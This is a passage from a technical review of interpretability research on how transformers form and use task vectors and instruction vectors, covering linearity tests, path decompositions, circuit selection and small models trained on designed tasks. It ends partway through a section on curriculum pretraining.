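*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that a task vector works like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the real ones. The argument starts with a simplified transformer that has linear attention and no MLP blocks. Given examples with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ, one layer of this model can estimate the task as a matrix proportional to

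y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ,

and multiply it by the query to get an answer. Each term is a matrix of rank one, which means that it sends every query to a multiple of the same vector. The sum of many terms can have a higher rank and represent more complicated tasks. If a task vector replaces all the examples with one combined example (x̄, ȳ), however, only the rank-one matrix ȳx̄ᵀ remains.

Such a matrix cannot generally swap two items. Suppose it sends x to y and y back to x. Since both outputs are multiples of ȳ, y must equal cx for some number c. Applying the matrix to x gives cx, so applying it to y = cx gives c²x. This has to equal x, so c is 1 or −1. The matrix can therefore swap x only with itself or with −x.

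Tests of this prediction in Llama 7B used tasks that run in both directions, such as changing lowercase letters to uppercase and the reverse. All of these results use ten examples.

| Task | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with a task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% | 91% |
| Uppercase to lowercase | 100% | 99% |
| Switch to the other case | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense to past tense | 98% | 91% |
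| Past tense to present tense | 99% | 96% |
| Switch to the other tense | 52% | 33% |
| Copy a letter | 100% | 98% |
| Give an antonym | 83% | 73% |

Letter case gives the clearest result because the examples themselves still worked perfectly. Copying and antonyms did not fail in the same way, and the researchers interpret them as the two permitted cases, with an antonym corresponding roughly to −x.

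The derivation cannot describe Llama 7B exactly. A rank-one matrix sends every letter to a multiple of one vector, so scoring the results linearly could produce at most two different top answers. Yet the task vector converted 91% of lowercase letters correctly. The model's weights must supply information about each letter that the derivation leaves out.

The 55% result could also be due to the choice of dummy query. If the dummy query in the source prompt is a lowercase letter, the state after it may already specify "change to uppercase" rather than the complete task of switching case. The vector would then work for about half of the new queries. Comparing vectors from lowercase and uppercase dummy queries would help distinguish this explanation from a limit on what any single vector can express.

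### Linear with respect to what?

We cannot tell from the architecture alone how linearly a model uses a task vector. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt points out that a hidden state is the sum of the outputs of all earlier blocks, and is therefore a linear function of them. But this linearity also holds trivially in a network without residual connections, where the latest block's output has a weight of one and all the others have a weight of zero. Hewitt suggests that residual connections may make additive mechanisms easier to learn, and argues that researchers should judge interventions by their results.

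The experiments support or challenge four separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a given set of prompts, the effect is linear in the added vector | Yang and colleagues | Approximately true at most layers for SST-2, near one strength |
| Effects at different layers add | Bigoulaeva and colleagues | Not generally true for instruction vectors |
| Contributions from different examples add | Wang and colleagues | Approximately true while the function vector forms |
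| One linear map serves all tasks and queries | No direct test; Wessel gives indirect evidence | Unlikely where the answer depends on which token the model copies |

An effect can be linear in each of two vectors without being additive. Suppose a model's output is the product pq, where p depends on the state at one layer and q on the state at another. Both are 1 before an intervention. Raising either alone to 3 increases the output by 2, but raising both increases it by 8. The output is still linear in p when q is fixed. Yang and colleagues fitted their matrix for one layer at a time, so their result does not rule out that changing two layers together has a larger effect than the sum of changing each alone.

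Their experiments with several layers do not fill this gap. Copying hidden states from prompts with examples into every fourth layer, instead of one, lowered average accuracy from 37.8% to 19.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. But accuracy is a poor measure of additivity, because it depends only on whether the right answer ranks first. For example, when Wessel copied head outputs from prompts with ten ABA examples into prompts with none, the induction heads raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy by 30 points and the retrieval heads by 16.5. Both groups together raised it by 55 points, more than the sum of the separate gains. In Llama 3.1 8B, the separate gains were 33 and 45.5 points, and the joint gain was 69.5, less than their sum.

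Later layers can also act linearly on the task vector while applying a different map for each query. In the network that returns x or −x, as t moves from 0 to 1, the output is 1 − 2t for x = 1 and −1 + 2t for x = −1, so the slopes are opposite. A direct test of whether one map works across tasks and queries in a real model would fit a matrix on some of them, then use it to predict the effects of vectors for other tasks on new queries. The SST-2 experiment tested only new vectors for the same task.

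How linearly later layers act on a vector also depends on its position. Yang and colleagues mostly added vectors to the last token, whereas an instruction vector can reach that token only through attention. The instruction vector therefore has more opportunity to change attention weights, which are a nonlinear function of the hidden states.

### Why a flexible nonlinear map proves little

If a linear map fails but a neural network fits well, the good fit is only weak evidence that the model uses the task vector nonlinearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show why in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which studies causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher first fits an alignment map, which identifies the part of the hidden state that corresponds to each variable in the algorithm. The researcher then exchanges that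 part between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Most researchers restrict the alignment map to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify each input from its state and compute the algorithm's result itself. Another assumption is that the hidden states can produce every possible output, so the map can always supply a state that leads to the required answer.

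An experiment confirmed the problem using a task where a model must identify who receives something, as in "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to". With a nonlinear alignment map, language models with random weights passed 100% of the exchange tests, although they had learned nothing about English.

The concern that a fitted map could solve the task by itself does not apply to every claim of nonlinear use. Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied complete hidden states and measured the output, so their result does not depend on such a map. A linear map might also solve the task by itself, especially when it has 17 million adjustable entries. But the complexity of the map can be informative. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match.

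## Tracing paths from the end of the instruction to the answer

Patching can show that the states at the end of an instruction affect the answer, often more in combination than alone, but it can't show how later layers use them. Methods for finding circuits usually patch one component at a time and can miss these combined effects, so Bigoulaeva and colleagues developed a method that leaves the model's run unchanged. They split the run into paths from each input token to the output and looked for paths that favour the right answer. They concluded that instruction vectors are circuit selectors, meaning that later layers process the query through different paths depending on the task state formed earlier.

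### Replacing each nonlinearity with a matrix

A ReLU multiplies a positive number by one and any other number by zero. For a known input m, an MLP block with ReLU units is therefore equivalent to a matrix:

W₂R(W₁m) = W₂DW₁m = Vm.

D is a diagonal matrix with a one for every unit that is on and a zero for every unit that is off. V gives the block's exact output for m and for any other input that leaves the same units on. An input that switches a unit on or off changes D and therefore V.

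Normalisation becomes a matrix in a similar way. If the size that RMSNorm divides by stays at its value in the current run, the operation is a diagonal matrix: N₁ for the attention block and N₂ for the MLP. The attention weights also have to stay at their current values. Let a_hj be the weight that head h gives token j when it updates token i, and let W_h be the fixed matrix that the head applies to token j's state. An OLMo 2 layer then computes

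m_i = x_i + N₁ Σ a_hj W_h x_j
y_i = m_i + N₂V m_i = (I + N₂V) m_i,

where the sum covers all heads and tokens and I is the identity matrix. Substituting the first line into the second gives

y_i = (I + N₂V) x_i + Σ (I + N₂V) N₁ a_hj W_h x_j.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues' formula applies normalisation after each addition, but the paths are the same. With H heads, information can reach token i in H + 1 ways, either from the token's own earlier state or through one of the heads. It can then go through the MLP or bypass it, which makes 2(H + 1) kinds of path per layer, or 34 in the 1B model. Joining paths across layers gives the output as a sum of terms, each of which multiplies one token's initial vector by a chain of matrices.

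OLMo 2's MLPs complicate this because each unit multiplies two functions of the state, and a product can be turned into a linear map by holding either factor fixed. If the factors are p = 2 and q = 3, holding q fixed gives 3p and holding p fixed gives 2q. Both equal 6, but a path that supplied half of p and none of q contributes 3 under the first map and nothing under the second. Bigoulaeva and colleagues explain the method for functions of a single input, such as ReLU, and do not say which factor they held fixed.

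*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) showed that matrices of this kind can reproduce a whole model's output. Golden froze one factor of each product, along with the normalisation and the attention weights, in several model families including OLMo 2. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. Each map is accurate only at the input it was computed for. For example, z² equals 3z at z = 3, but at z = 3.1 the frozen map 3z gives 9.3, while the true value is 9.61. The decomposition therefore describes one run accurately but doesn't predict the effect of changing the instruction.

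### The four-unit example again

The small network from the opening section, which returns x for task 0 and −x for task 1, shows what selecting a circuit means. With M = 1 and a nonzero x between −1 and 1, exactly one of its four ReLU units is on.

| Task t | Query x | Unit that is on | Weight in × weight out | Map from x to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | First | 1 × 1 | +1 |
| 0 | −0.8 | Second | −1 × −1 | +1 |
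| 1 | 0.8 | Fourth | 1 × −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.8 | Third | −1 × 1 | −1 |

The network's weights are the same in every row, but the map from x to the output changes sign with t.

The paths from t to the output show little of this. When t = 0, every path from t contributes zero, because each one multiplies t by a number. When t = 1 and x = 0.8, the path from t contributes −1, and a constant in the fourth unit cancels it. A method that scores a token by what its own paths add to the output can therefore miss a token that mainly selects which paths from other tokens contribute.

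### Which tokens send the most high-ranking paths

The number of paths grows too fast with depth for anyone to examine them all. Bigoulaeva and colleagues followed each head only to the k tokens with the largest attention weights, for k = 1, 2 and 3. They calculated each path's contribution to the logits and kept the path if the right answer ranked in the top 100 tokens. They analyzed only the 1B models because of memory limits. Even with k = 1, and with the MLP and its bypass counted as one step, 17¹⁶ (about 5 × 10¹⁹) paths lead to the last token. The search must have discarded most of them before scoring, but the paper does not describe how.

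No token had more than a few thousand high-ranking paths. The full stop at the end of the instruction usually had the most among the tokens examined. If high-ranking paths were spread at random, their number should instead fall steadily from the start of the prompt to the end, because earlier tokens have more possible routes to the output.

However, the comparison covers few of the instruction's own words. For the antonym task, the full stop is token 8 and the reported shares cover tokens 7 to 16, so they include only one earlier token of the instruction. When k was above 1, more high-ranking paths started at that token, the end of the word "antonym", than at the full stop. The researchers suggest this is because the antonym task is more open-ended and leaves the model more possible answers to choose from, but a simpler explanation is that the word names the task.

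The can-fly instruction has two sentences: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." The first full stop was the source of the most high-ranking paths. Because the first sentence is already a complete instruction, Bigoulaeva and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model forms a task state as soon as it can. But the first full stop is token 11 and the second is token 19, so more routes are possible from the first, which could also explain the result. Putting the "Print" sentence first would separate the two explanations.

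Path counts also have two problems as a measure. First, they use rank and ignore the size of each path's contribution. Attention weights are positive, so a smaller weight shrinks a path's contribution without changing how the tokens rank. A path that adds almost nothing to the answer's logit can therefore count as much as one that determines the answer. Second, some paths rank the answer highly by chance. OLMo 2's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so roughly one path in a thousand would put the answer in the top 100 by chance, and tokens with more paths accumulate more of these chance results.

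Second, each path starts from a token's initial vector, which is the same for every full stop. Suppose the full stop picks up task information from "antonym" in layer 3 and passes it to the query. The path carrying this information starts at "antonym", so the method counts it under "antonym" and not under the full stop. A path that starts at the full stop can become specific to the task only through the matrices along the way. The count therefore doesn't directly measure how much the instruction vector contributes.

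### Heads shared by the two adjective tasks

To test whether different instructions lead to different circuits, Bigoulaeva and colleagues recorded how often each attention head lay on a high-ranking path from the end-of-instruction token, then compared the antonym and comparative tasks. The overlap in the table is the Jaccard similarity, the number of heads active in both tasks divided by the number active in at least one.

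| Model | Attended tokens (k) | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.762 | 0.500 | 0.714 |
| SFT | 1 | 0.952 | 0.333 | 0.727 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.909 | 0.286 | 0.500 |
| Base | 2 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.577 |
| SFT | 2 | 0.933 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| DPO | 2 | 0.935 | 0.700 | 0.826 |
| Base | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.806 |
| DPO | 3 | 0.969 | 0.679 | 0.769 |

The SFT model could not be run with k = 3. The captions all give 100 samples, but the list of running times gives 100 for k = 1, 20 for k = 2 and 15 for k = 3.

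The researchers conclude that nearly identical circuits build the instruction vector in the early layers, and that the vector then determines which task-specific circuits operate later. The k = 1 figures for the SFT and DPO models fit this account best, with overlap above 0.9 in the first layers and about 0.3 in the middle ones. This difference between layers shrinks as k grows. With k = 3, the base model uses the same heads for both tasks up to layer 9.

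The choice of k affects which heads are active more than the choice of task does. For the same task, the heads active with k = 1 and those active with k = 2 overlapped by only 0.24–0.48 in layers 14 and 15, less than the overlap between the two tasks in layers 10–15 at any k. The active heads changed much less between k = 2 and k = 3, with overlaps of 0.64–0.90. The most stable settings therefore also have relatively small differences between tasks.

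The early layers should show high overlap whatever the mechanism, because the two prompts share most of their tokens and a shared token enters the first layer with the same vector in both. The token just before the full stop differs between the instructions ("form" in one, the end of "antonym" in the other), and its early overlap was 0–0.375 with k = 1.

The lower overlap in later layers could also have a simpler cause, which is that a path's rank depends on the answer and the two tasks have different answers. The same path could rank high when scored against "hotter" and low when scored against "cold", so the lists of active heads could differ even if the model did the same thing in both runs. Scoring each prompt's paths against the other task's answer would show how much of the difference comes from the scoring.

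The late difference is also not specific to the end of the instruction. In the base model, the overlap in layers 10–15 was the same for paths from the full stop, the token before it and the token after it (0.714 with k = 1 and 0.577 with k = 2). If the instruction vector were the reason its paths went through these heads, we would expect the overlap for the full stop to differ from the other two.

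Bigoulaeva and colleagues also connect head activity with the effects of copying instruction vectors at three layers at once. In the SFT model on the antonym task, five of the 16 layers had similar head activity with k = 1 and k = 2. Nine of the ten most effective three-layer patches include at least one of these five layers, but so do 71% of all possible three-layer combinations. Layer 3 also appears in nine of the ten, although its head activity with k = 1 and k = 2 had a correlation of −0.10.

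The overlap figures cover only one pair of tasks. For the animal tasks, the researchers mapped head activity with k = 1 and observed that the can-fly pattern at the first full stop resembled the colour pattern at the end of its instruction.

### Swapping the task state while holding attention fixed

Even a reliable difference between heads would only be a correlation, because both the instruction vector and the later heads depend on the words of the instruction. The method also takes the attention weights as given, even though they are one of the main places where selection could happen. For example, *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes heads that, in multiple-choice questions, pass on whichever option they attend to.

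A direct test would swap the instruction vector and then control what later layers can do with it:

1. Run the antonym and comparative prompts with the same adjective. Copy the end-of-instruction states from the comparative run into the antonym run, at several layers, and check whether the answer changes from "cold" to "hotter".
2. Repeat the swap while holding all later attention weights at their values from the original antonym run. If the answer no longer changes, the vector works by altering attention. Holding the MLP units' gates fixed tests the other route.
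3. Copy only the later attention weights from the comparative run, without the instruction vector, and check whether they are enough to change the answer.

In the four-unit network with x = 0.8, changing t from 0 to 1 normally changes the output from 0.8 to −0.8. When the second step keeps the first unit on and the others off, the output becomes x − 1 = −0.2. Changing t still shifts the output, but the coefficient of x remains +1, so the network no longer performs the second task.

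Two studies from autumn 2026 ran parts of this test in other settings. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, switched the task inside a model without changing the written instruction. Their prompts listed three numbered facts about whether there was a connection between two points, then asked about Fact 1 or Fact 2. They computed the average difference between the hidden states for the two questions. They used only prompts where both questions had the same answer, so that the difference would not simply encode an answer. They then added this difference before layer 12 in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B.

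Both models switched to the answer for the other fact on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and kept the right answer on all 512 where they agreed. Random changes of the same size changed no answers. Individual heads also began to respond to the other fact. In one late Gemma head, changing Fact 1 produced an average squared change in output of 16.4 before the edit and 0.14 after it, while changing Fact 2 produced 0.21 before and 16.7 after. Across all heads in the last third of the layers after the edit, the median shift was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen, on a scale where 1 is a complete switch.

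This is causal evidence that an internal task state can redirect later processing, but it suggests that a circuit selector can work without switching heads. The same heads took part in both tasks but responded to different facts, so a comparison of active heads would show complete overlap and miss the selection. Heads can also differ when no selection occurs, so head overlap is a poor test of selection.

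Mohapatra and Bassett also measured something close to the +1 and −1 of the small network. For each prompt, they estimated one linear map from an earlier head to a later head before the edit and another after it. They used these maps to predict how the later head would respond when they changed a fact at the earlier head. If the relationship between the heads did not depend on the task, the average of the two maps should predict as well as the current task's map. Compared with the average, the current task's map reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen, so the evidence for a task-dependent map between these two heads is much weaker in Qwen.

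The edit changed more than the instruction vector, covering every token from the fact number to the end of the prompt, including the token where the model gives its answer. The facts also came before the question. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a state formed before the query can produce the same switch. It also doesn't identify how the switch works. Restoring either of two later heads to its original output undid only 0.6–1.6% of the shift in the answer's score, so the effect must spread over many components.

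Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, tested the role of attention weights more directly. They used a small looped transformer, which applies the same layers several times, to follow paths through a graph. They kept the model's own weights fixed and trained two linear maps to adjust its hidden states before an extra loop. From the same starting states, one map made the loop advance one step with 99.6% accuracy, and the other two steps with 98.2% accuracy.

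Next, they copied the attention weights, but not the content that attention reads, from a run with such an adjustment into a run without one. Across three small models, this raised average accuracy on the one-step task from 39.2% to 61.6%. Copying weights in the opposite direction lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, had to work out who holds a letter after eight transfers. It answered none of 256 questions correctly without the adjustment, 251 with it, and 248 with only the copied attention weights of 16 heads. Copying the content instead of the weights gave no correct answers.

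Attention weights can therefore account for most of a selection in one model and only part of it in others. The adjustment was a map trained for the purpose, and in Ouro it acted before each of the last three loops. An ordinary instruction vector might have a weaker effect or act through a different path.

Evidence from ordinary prompts also suggests that a task signal changes what later heads retrieve. Yang and colleagues identified heads whose outputs decode to task words and strengthened them in prompts where the model had failed. More of the later retrieval heads then produced the right answer, and each gave it a higher logit. But the researchers did not hold the attention weights fixed, so the result does not show whether the signal changed where the retrieval heads attended or what they read from those positions.

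### Whether instruction tuning is indispensable

Bigoulaeva and colleagues claim that base models can form the same task states, but that instruction tuning is necessary for those states to select circuits. The overlap figures give mixed support. With k = 1, overlap drops from layers 0–2 to layers 10–15 by 0.05 in the base model, 0.23 in the SFT model and 0.41 in the DPO model, which is consistent with the claim. With k = 2, the order reverses, with drops of 0.42 in the base model, 0.18 in the SFT model and 0.11 in the DPO model. With k = 3, the drop is about 0.2 in both models they tested.

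The results for the middle layers fit the claim better, since the overlap in layers 6–9 is lower in the tuned models at every k. But a difference in degree would not make tuning necessary. Patching base-model instruction vectors also improved the right answer's rank, so the base model's later layers can already use them to some extent.

Research on a different behaviour suggests that tuning can change how strongly a model uses a circuit without building a new one. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on prompts that contradict a known fact, such as a statement that Lionel Messi plays basketball. When these prompts were short, the base models gave the false answer 65–87% of the time and the tuned models 22–37%. Yet the most important heads in the two versions overlapped by 0.60–0.82. Suppressing the five heads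 that most favoured the prompt's answer made the base models give that answer 31–83 percentage points less often, while suppressing random late heads had almost no effect.

Pandere and colleagues treat an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low. They chose heads differently, so their thresholds do not apply exactly here. By that standard, though, the two adjective tasks would share most of their late heads in nearly every setting with k = 2 or 3.

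Running the swap on the base, SFT and DPO models would test the claim about tuning directly. If only tuned models use instruction vectors to select circuits, holding the later attention weights and MLP gates fixed should greatly weaken the swap's effect in the SFT and DPO models and make little difference in the base model.

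## Small transformers trained to tell tasks apart

Experiments on large language models cannot easily show why task states become separable, because nobody knows exactly which tasks the training text contained. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on tasks they design, and checking whether the separation of task states and accuracy improve together during training. Most of these experiments have no instructions, so the model has to infer the task from examples or from earlier parts of a sequence.

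### Clusters that form as a model learns artificial instructions

Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, did use instructions, but these were strings of arbitrary symbols rather than human language. They trained a six-layer transformer with 23 million parameters on 50 tasks, each pairing five input symbols with output symbols. Each instruction is generated from a pattern, and one task can have up to six patterns. The prompt gives an instruction and one input symbol, and the model has to predict the output symbol. Tasks share input symbols, so the input alone does not reveal the task. The training data included every input–output pair but only some of the instructions, to test whether the model could recognise tasks from new instructions.

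K-means grouped the hidden states at the input symbol, which corresponds to the query, by finding a centre for each cluster and assigning every state to the nearest one. The match between clusters and tasks improved throughout training and ended high, including for new instructions. Instructions with different patterns ended up together if they specified the same task. Changing one word in some training instructions created a new task with the same inputs but different outputs. The model mostly placed these altered instructions in a different cluster from the originals, so it was not simply grouping similar strings.

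Clusters found by k-means have flat boundaries. A state h is closer to centre c₁ than to centre c₂ when

2h·(c₂ − c₁) < |c₂|² − |c₁|²,

which is a linear condition on h. A perfect match with the tasks would therefore imply linear separability, but only if k-means worked on the original states. Wu and Varshney sometimes applied the nonlinear t-SNE first. Their choice of token also matters. At the input symbol the model may already be computing the answer, which is the same for every wording of a task, so part of the clustering could reflect answers and not a task state formed beforehand.

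Accuracy stayed near zero for the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose sharply. During training, it correlated with cluster quality in the upper layers, with a coefficient above 0.6. But any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this does not show that clustering improves accuracy.

Wu and Varshney added a special token to the end of each instruction and trained a small transformer to predict the task's label at that token, before training it on any input–output pairs. The model then learned the tasks faster and reached higher accuracy on new instructions than one pretrained on the instructions alone. Like the full stop in "Given an adjective, state its antonym.", the special token comes before the query, so the result suggests that a task representation formed at that point can be useful. But the labels also showed which instructions belonged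 to the same task, and the comparison model never received that information.

Wu and Varshney repeated the cluster analysis on five open language models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, using reworded English instructions for 16 tasks. The clusters matched three broad categories (translation, grammar and general knowledge) with F1 scores of 0.89–0.96, in both base and instruction-tuned models. For the 16 individual tasks, the scores were only 0.47–0.65. The query word can also reveal the category, since a French word suggests translation and a country's name suggests general knowledge. The probe on base OLMo 2 models is stronger evidence that separability does not depend on instruction tuning.

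### Separate states and separate computations

Training rewards only correct answers, but a model's representations may still cluster by task because different tasks require different processing. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with a 12-layer transformer that learned regression problems from examples. Each example contains 16 numbers, divided by position into four groups of four, and a result, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in one group plus some noise. The task is defined by which group is used, and the weights change with every prompt. If the model has identified the group, it can estimate the four weights from about four examples; otherwise, it may need as many as 16.

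In the main run, the layer 5 states for one group separated from the rest first, and the error on that group fell abruptly. The errors on the other three groups fell later, when their states separated. In one of three repeat runs, the errors on all four groups fell together, so the order of learning is not fixed.

Han and colleagues also replaced the layer 5 state with the average state for another group. While three of the four groups still overlapped, swaps among those three raised the error only slightly, but swaps between them and the separated group raised it sharply. Once all four had separated, every swap raised the error noticeably. Han and colleagues conclude that separate states and group-specific computations develop together. The increases in error are good evidence that later layers use the task state. Swaps among overlapping groups are less informative, because those groups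 have similar average states and exchanging them changes little whatever the later layers do.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced such a switch through a transformer with two layers and hidden states of 64 numbers. The model reads sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain has its own table of these probabilities for ten symbols, and the model can identify the chain only from the sequence itself.

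When the training set contains few chains, the model memorises their tables and works out which chain it is reading:

1. The first attention block gives each token information about the previous symbol.
2. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector λ.
3. The second attention block averages these vectors over the sequence, φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), which gives a task vector for the chain.
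4. The second MLP combines φ with the current symbol to predict the next one.

The researchers took φ from one chain's sequence and put it into another chain's sequence. The model then predicted the next symbol using the first chain's table, although the current symbol still came from the second chain.

Adding a fixed, task-dependent amount to each symbol's score would not generally work, because the right prediction depends on the combination of chain and current symbol. The output of the earlier four-unit network depended on the combination of t and x in the same way. The second MLP therefore has to apply a different rule to the same symbol depending on the chain. It can do this for complicated tables because its weights store them. The limit on single task vectors in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* comes from a model without MLP blocks.

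The model does not always form a task vector of this kind. With more than about 94 chains, it first learned to look up what had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, which works for any chain without a memorised table. With further training it could still switch to memorising, but Gibson and colleagues estimate that it no longer does so beyond around 7,000 chains. They looked for the cause in a simplified network and found that using the task vector was harder than forming it. Enlarging the part that forms the vector barely changed how many chains the network could memorise, while removing one layer from the part that uses it cut the number about tenfold.

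A language model could switch between stored procedures in the same way, but task information takes a much simpler route in the small model. All of it reaches the second MLP through one averaged vector at the token where the model makes its prediction. In the language model, an instruction vector forms at an earlier token, and later tokens can bypass it.

### How well separation predicts accuracy

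Han and colleagues then tested whether separation predicts accuracy in pretrained language models. They used two families of tasks with similar inputs. In one, the model has to output the first word of a certain type in a sentence, such as the first noun or adverb. In the other, it has to combine two five-digit binary numbers with a logical operation such as AND or XOR. The prompts gave four examples and did not name the task.

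Their measure, task decodability, is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier. For each task, they took 100 hidden states at the token just before the answer. They set aside one state at a time, found its ten nearest neighbours among the rest, and predicted its task by majority vote. They reported the layer with the highest accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 15 of 32 for the word tasks and layer 13 for the binary tasks.

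This does not test linear separability. The classifier can succeed even when no flat boundary separates the tasks, for instance when each task's states form tight clusters at two opposite corners of a square. It can also miss small, consistent differences that a linear probe would find.

Models were generally more accurate on the tasks that were easier to decode. This held for Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B). Decodability and accuracy also rose together gradually during the pretraining of OLMo 7B, a predecessor of the OLMo 2 models. But a model may have seen some tasks more often, which could make them easier both to recognise and to carry out.

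The researchers intervened on the states of Llama 3.1 8B. For tasks with well-separated states, such as finding nouns or computing AND, inserting the average state for the correct task improved performance by up to about 14%, while inserting the average state from prompts with random answers reduced performance by up to about 15%. For poorly separated tasks, such as XOR, the gain was only about 2% and the loss about 6%. The state therefore affects performance, and the effect is larger for well-separated tasks.

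They also fine-tuned different parts of the model on each family of tasks. In another condition, they left the model unchanged and stated the task in the prompt, for example "Find the first noun in the sentence."

| Condition | Word tasks: decodability | Word tasks: accuracy | Binary tasks: decodability | Binary tasks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
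| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task stated in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Han and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning the first ten layers raised both measures more than the other kind of fine-tuning did. This fits their claim that better task states cause better performance, but those layers also process the query, and fine-tuning may have improved how they do so.

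The other rows show that accuracy depends on more than decodability. Fine-tuning the last ten layers could not change decodability, which the researchers measured at an earlier layer, but it still raised accuracy on the binary tasks by 40 percentage points. Much of the original failure must therefore have come from difficulty carrying out the operation, not from failing to separate it from the others.

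The row with the task stated in the prompt is closest to ordinary instruction following. For the word tasks, decodability in this row was slightly higher than after fine-tuning the first ten layers, but accuracy was only half as high. Han and colleagues warn that this decodability may partly reflect differences in the prompts' wording, since the binary tasks were already easy to decode in the earliest layers. Either way, a model can have almost perfectly distinct states for different instructions and still perform most of the tasks badly.

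### Mixtures of known tasks, and states for new ones

A model that infers its task from examples may need several before the evidence is clear. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) examined the model's hidden states before that point. The small transformers they trained had six layers for biased dice rolls and Markov chains, and 16 for linear regression. In the basic version, there are three possible tasks, such as three dice with different biases, and the model receives only the outcomes.

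They defined the task vector θₖ as the average hidden state late in sequences from task k, minus the average over all tasks. In most layers, the state after any number of tokens was close to

h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν,

where μ is the overall average and ν depends only on the current token. The weights β are never negative and add up to one. They closely followed the probability of each task given the sequence so far. If the rolls made the first die 70% likely and the others 20% and 10%, for instance, the weights would be near 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three task vectors form a triangle, and the states move from the middle towards one corner as evidence accumulates.

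To test whether later layers use this position, Yan and colleagues replaced the mixture in the state with a random one. The model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new mixture. For the Markov chains, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the implied predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the corners of the triangle to the wrong tasks, the divergence was still 0.14–0.20.

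The formula for h adds separate contributions from task and token. Yan and colleagues measured how well the formula holds by calculating how much of the systematic variation in the states comes from particular combinations of task and token.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

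A die's next roll does not depend on its last one, so the model does not need to combine the task with the current token. For a Markov chain it must combine them, and the share rises to about half. The high figure in the last layer is expected because the model computes its scores linearly from the final state, so that state must already reflect the combination. The early layers, which are more informative, hold the task and the token almost independently, and the network combines them only from layer 3 onwards. This is a small, measurable example of a task state that forms additively and is used nonlinearly by later layers, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose for instructions.

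Yan and colleagues then drew 90% of the training sequences from three main tasks and the other 10% from a varying number of minor tasks. With enough minor tasks, the model could also use statistics of the current sequence to handle tasks that were not in the training data. Its states for these new tasks were nearly perpendicular to the plane of the three main task vectors.

The two sets of directions had separate effects. The researchers suppressed each set in turn and measured how much of the benefit of reading the sequence disappeared. For the Markov chains, suppressing the plane of the task vectors removed all the benefit on the main tasks (the model did worse than with no context) but only 13% on new tasks. Suppressing a set of directions outside the plane removed 99.6% of the benefit on new tasks and 2% on the main ones.

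A probe trained on instructions for eight tasks finds directions that distinguish those eight, but the state for a ninth instruction might lie mostly in other directions. High accuracy on familiar tasks would then be weak evidence of how a model represents an unfamiliar one. Yan and colleagues found a similar geometry in pretrained models that inferred word tasks from examples, with Gemma 3 4B as an exception among the 12 models they tested, but they did not intervene on those models. It is unclear whether instructions produce the same geometry, since an unambiguous instruction may move the state directly to a corner of the triangle.

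The account also holds only for tasks that a compact state can summarise. In another experiment, the hidden task was a particular string of 20 balanced brackets scattered among random digits. The state depended on the whole history of brackets, and the researchers could not describe it with one stable vector per task.

### Good performance without a readable task state

Training a transformer on several tasks does not guarantee that a linear probe can identify them. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. Each prompt contained four solved examples and a new string, with no instruction. Some models were trained on equal numbers of copy-first and copy-last prompts throughout. The others began with 90% copy-last prompts and moved gradually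 to an equal mix.

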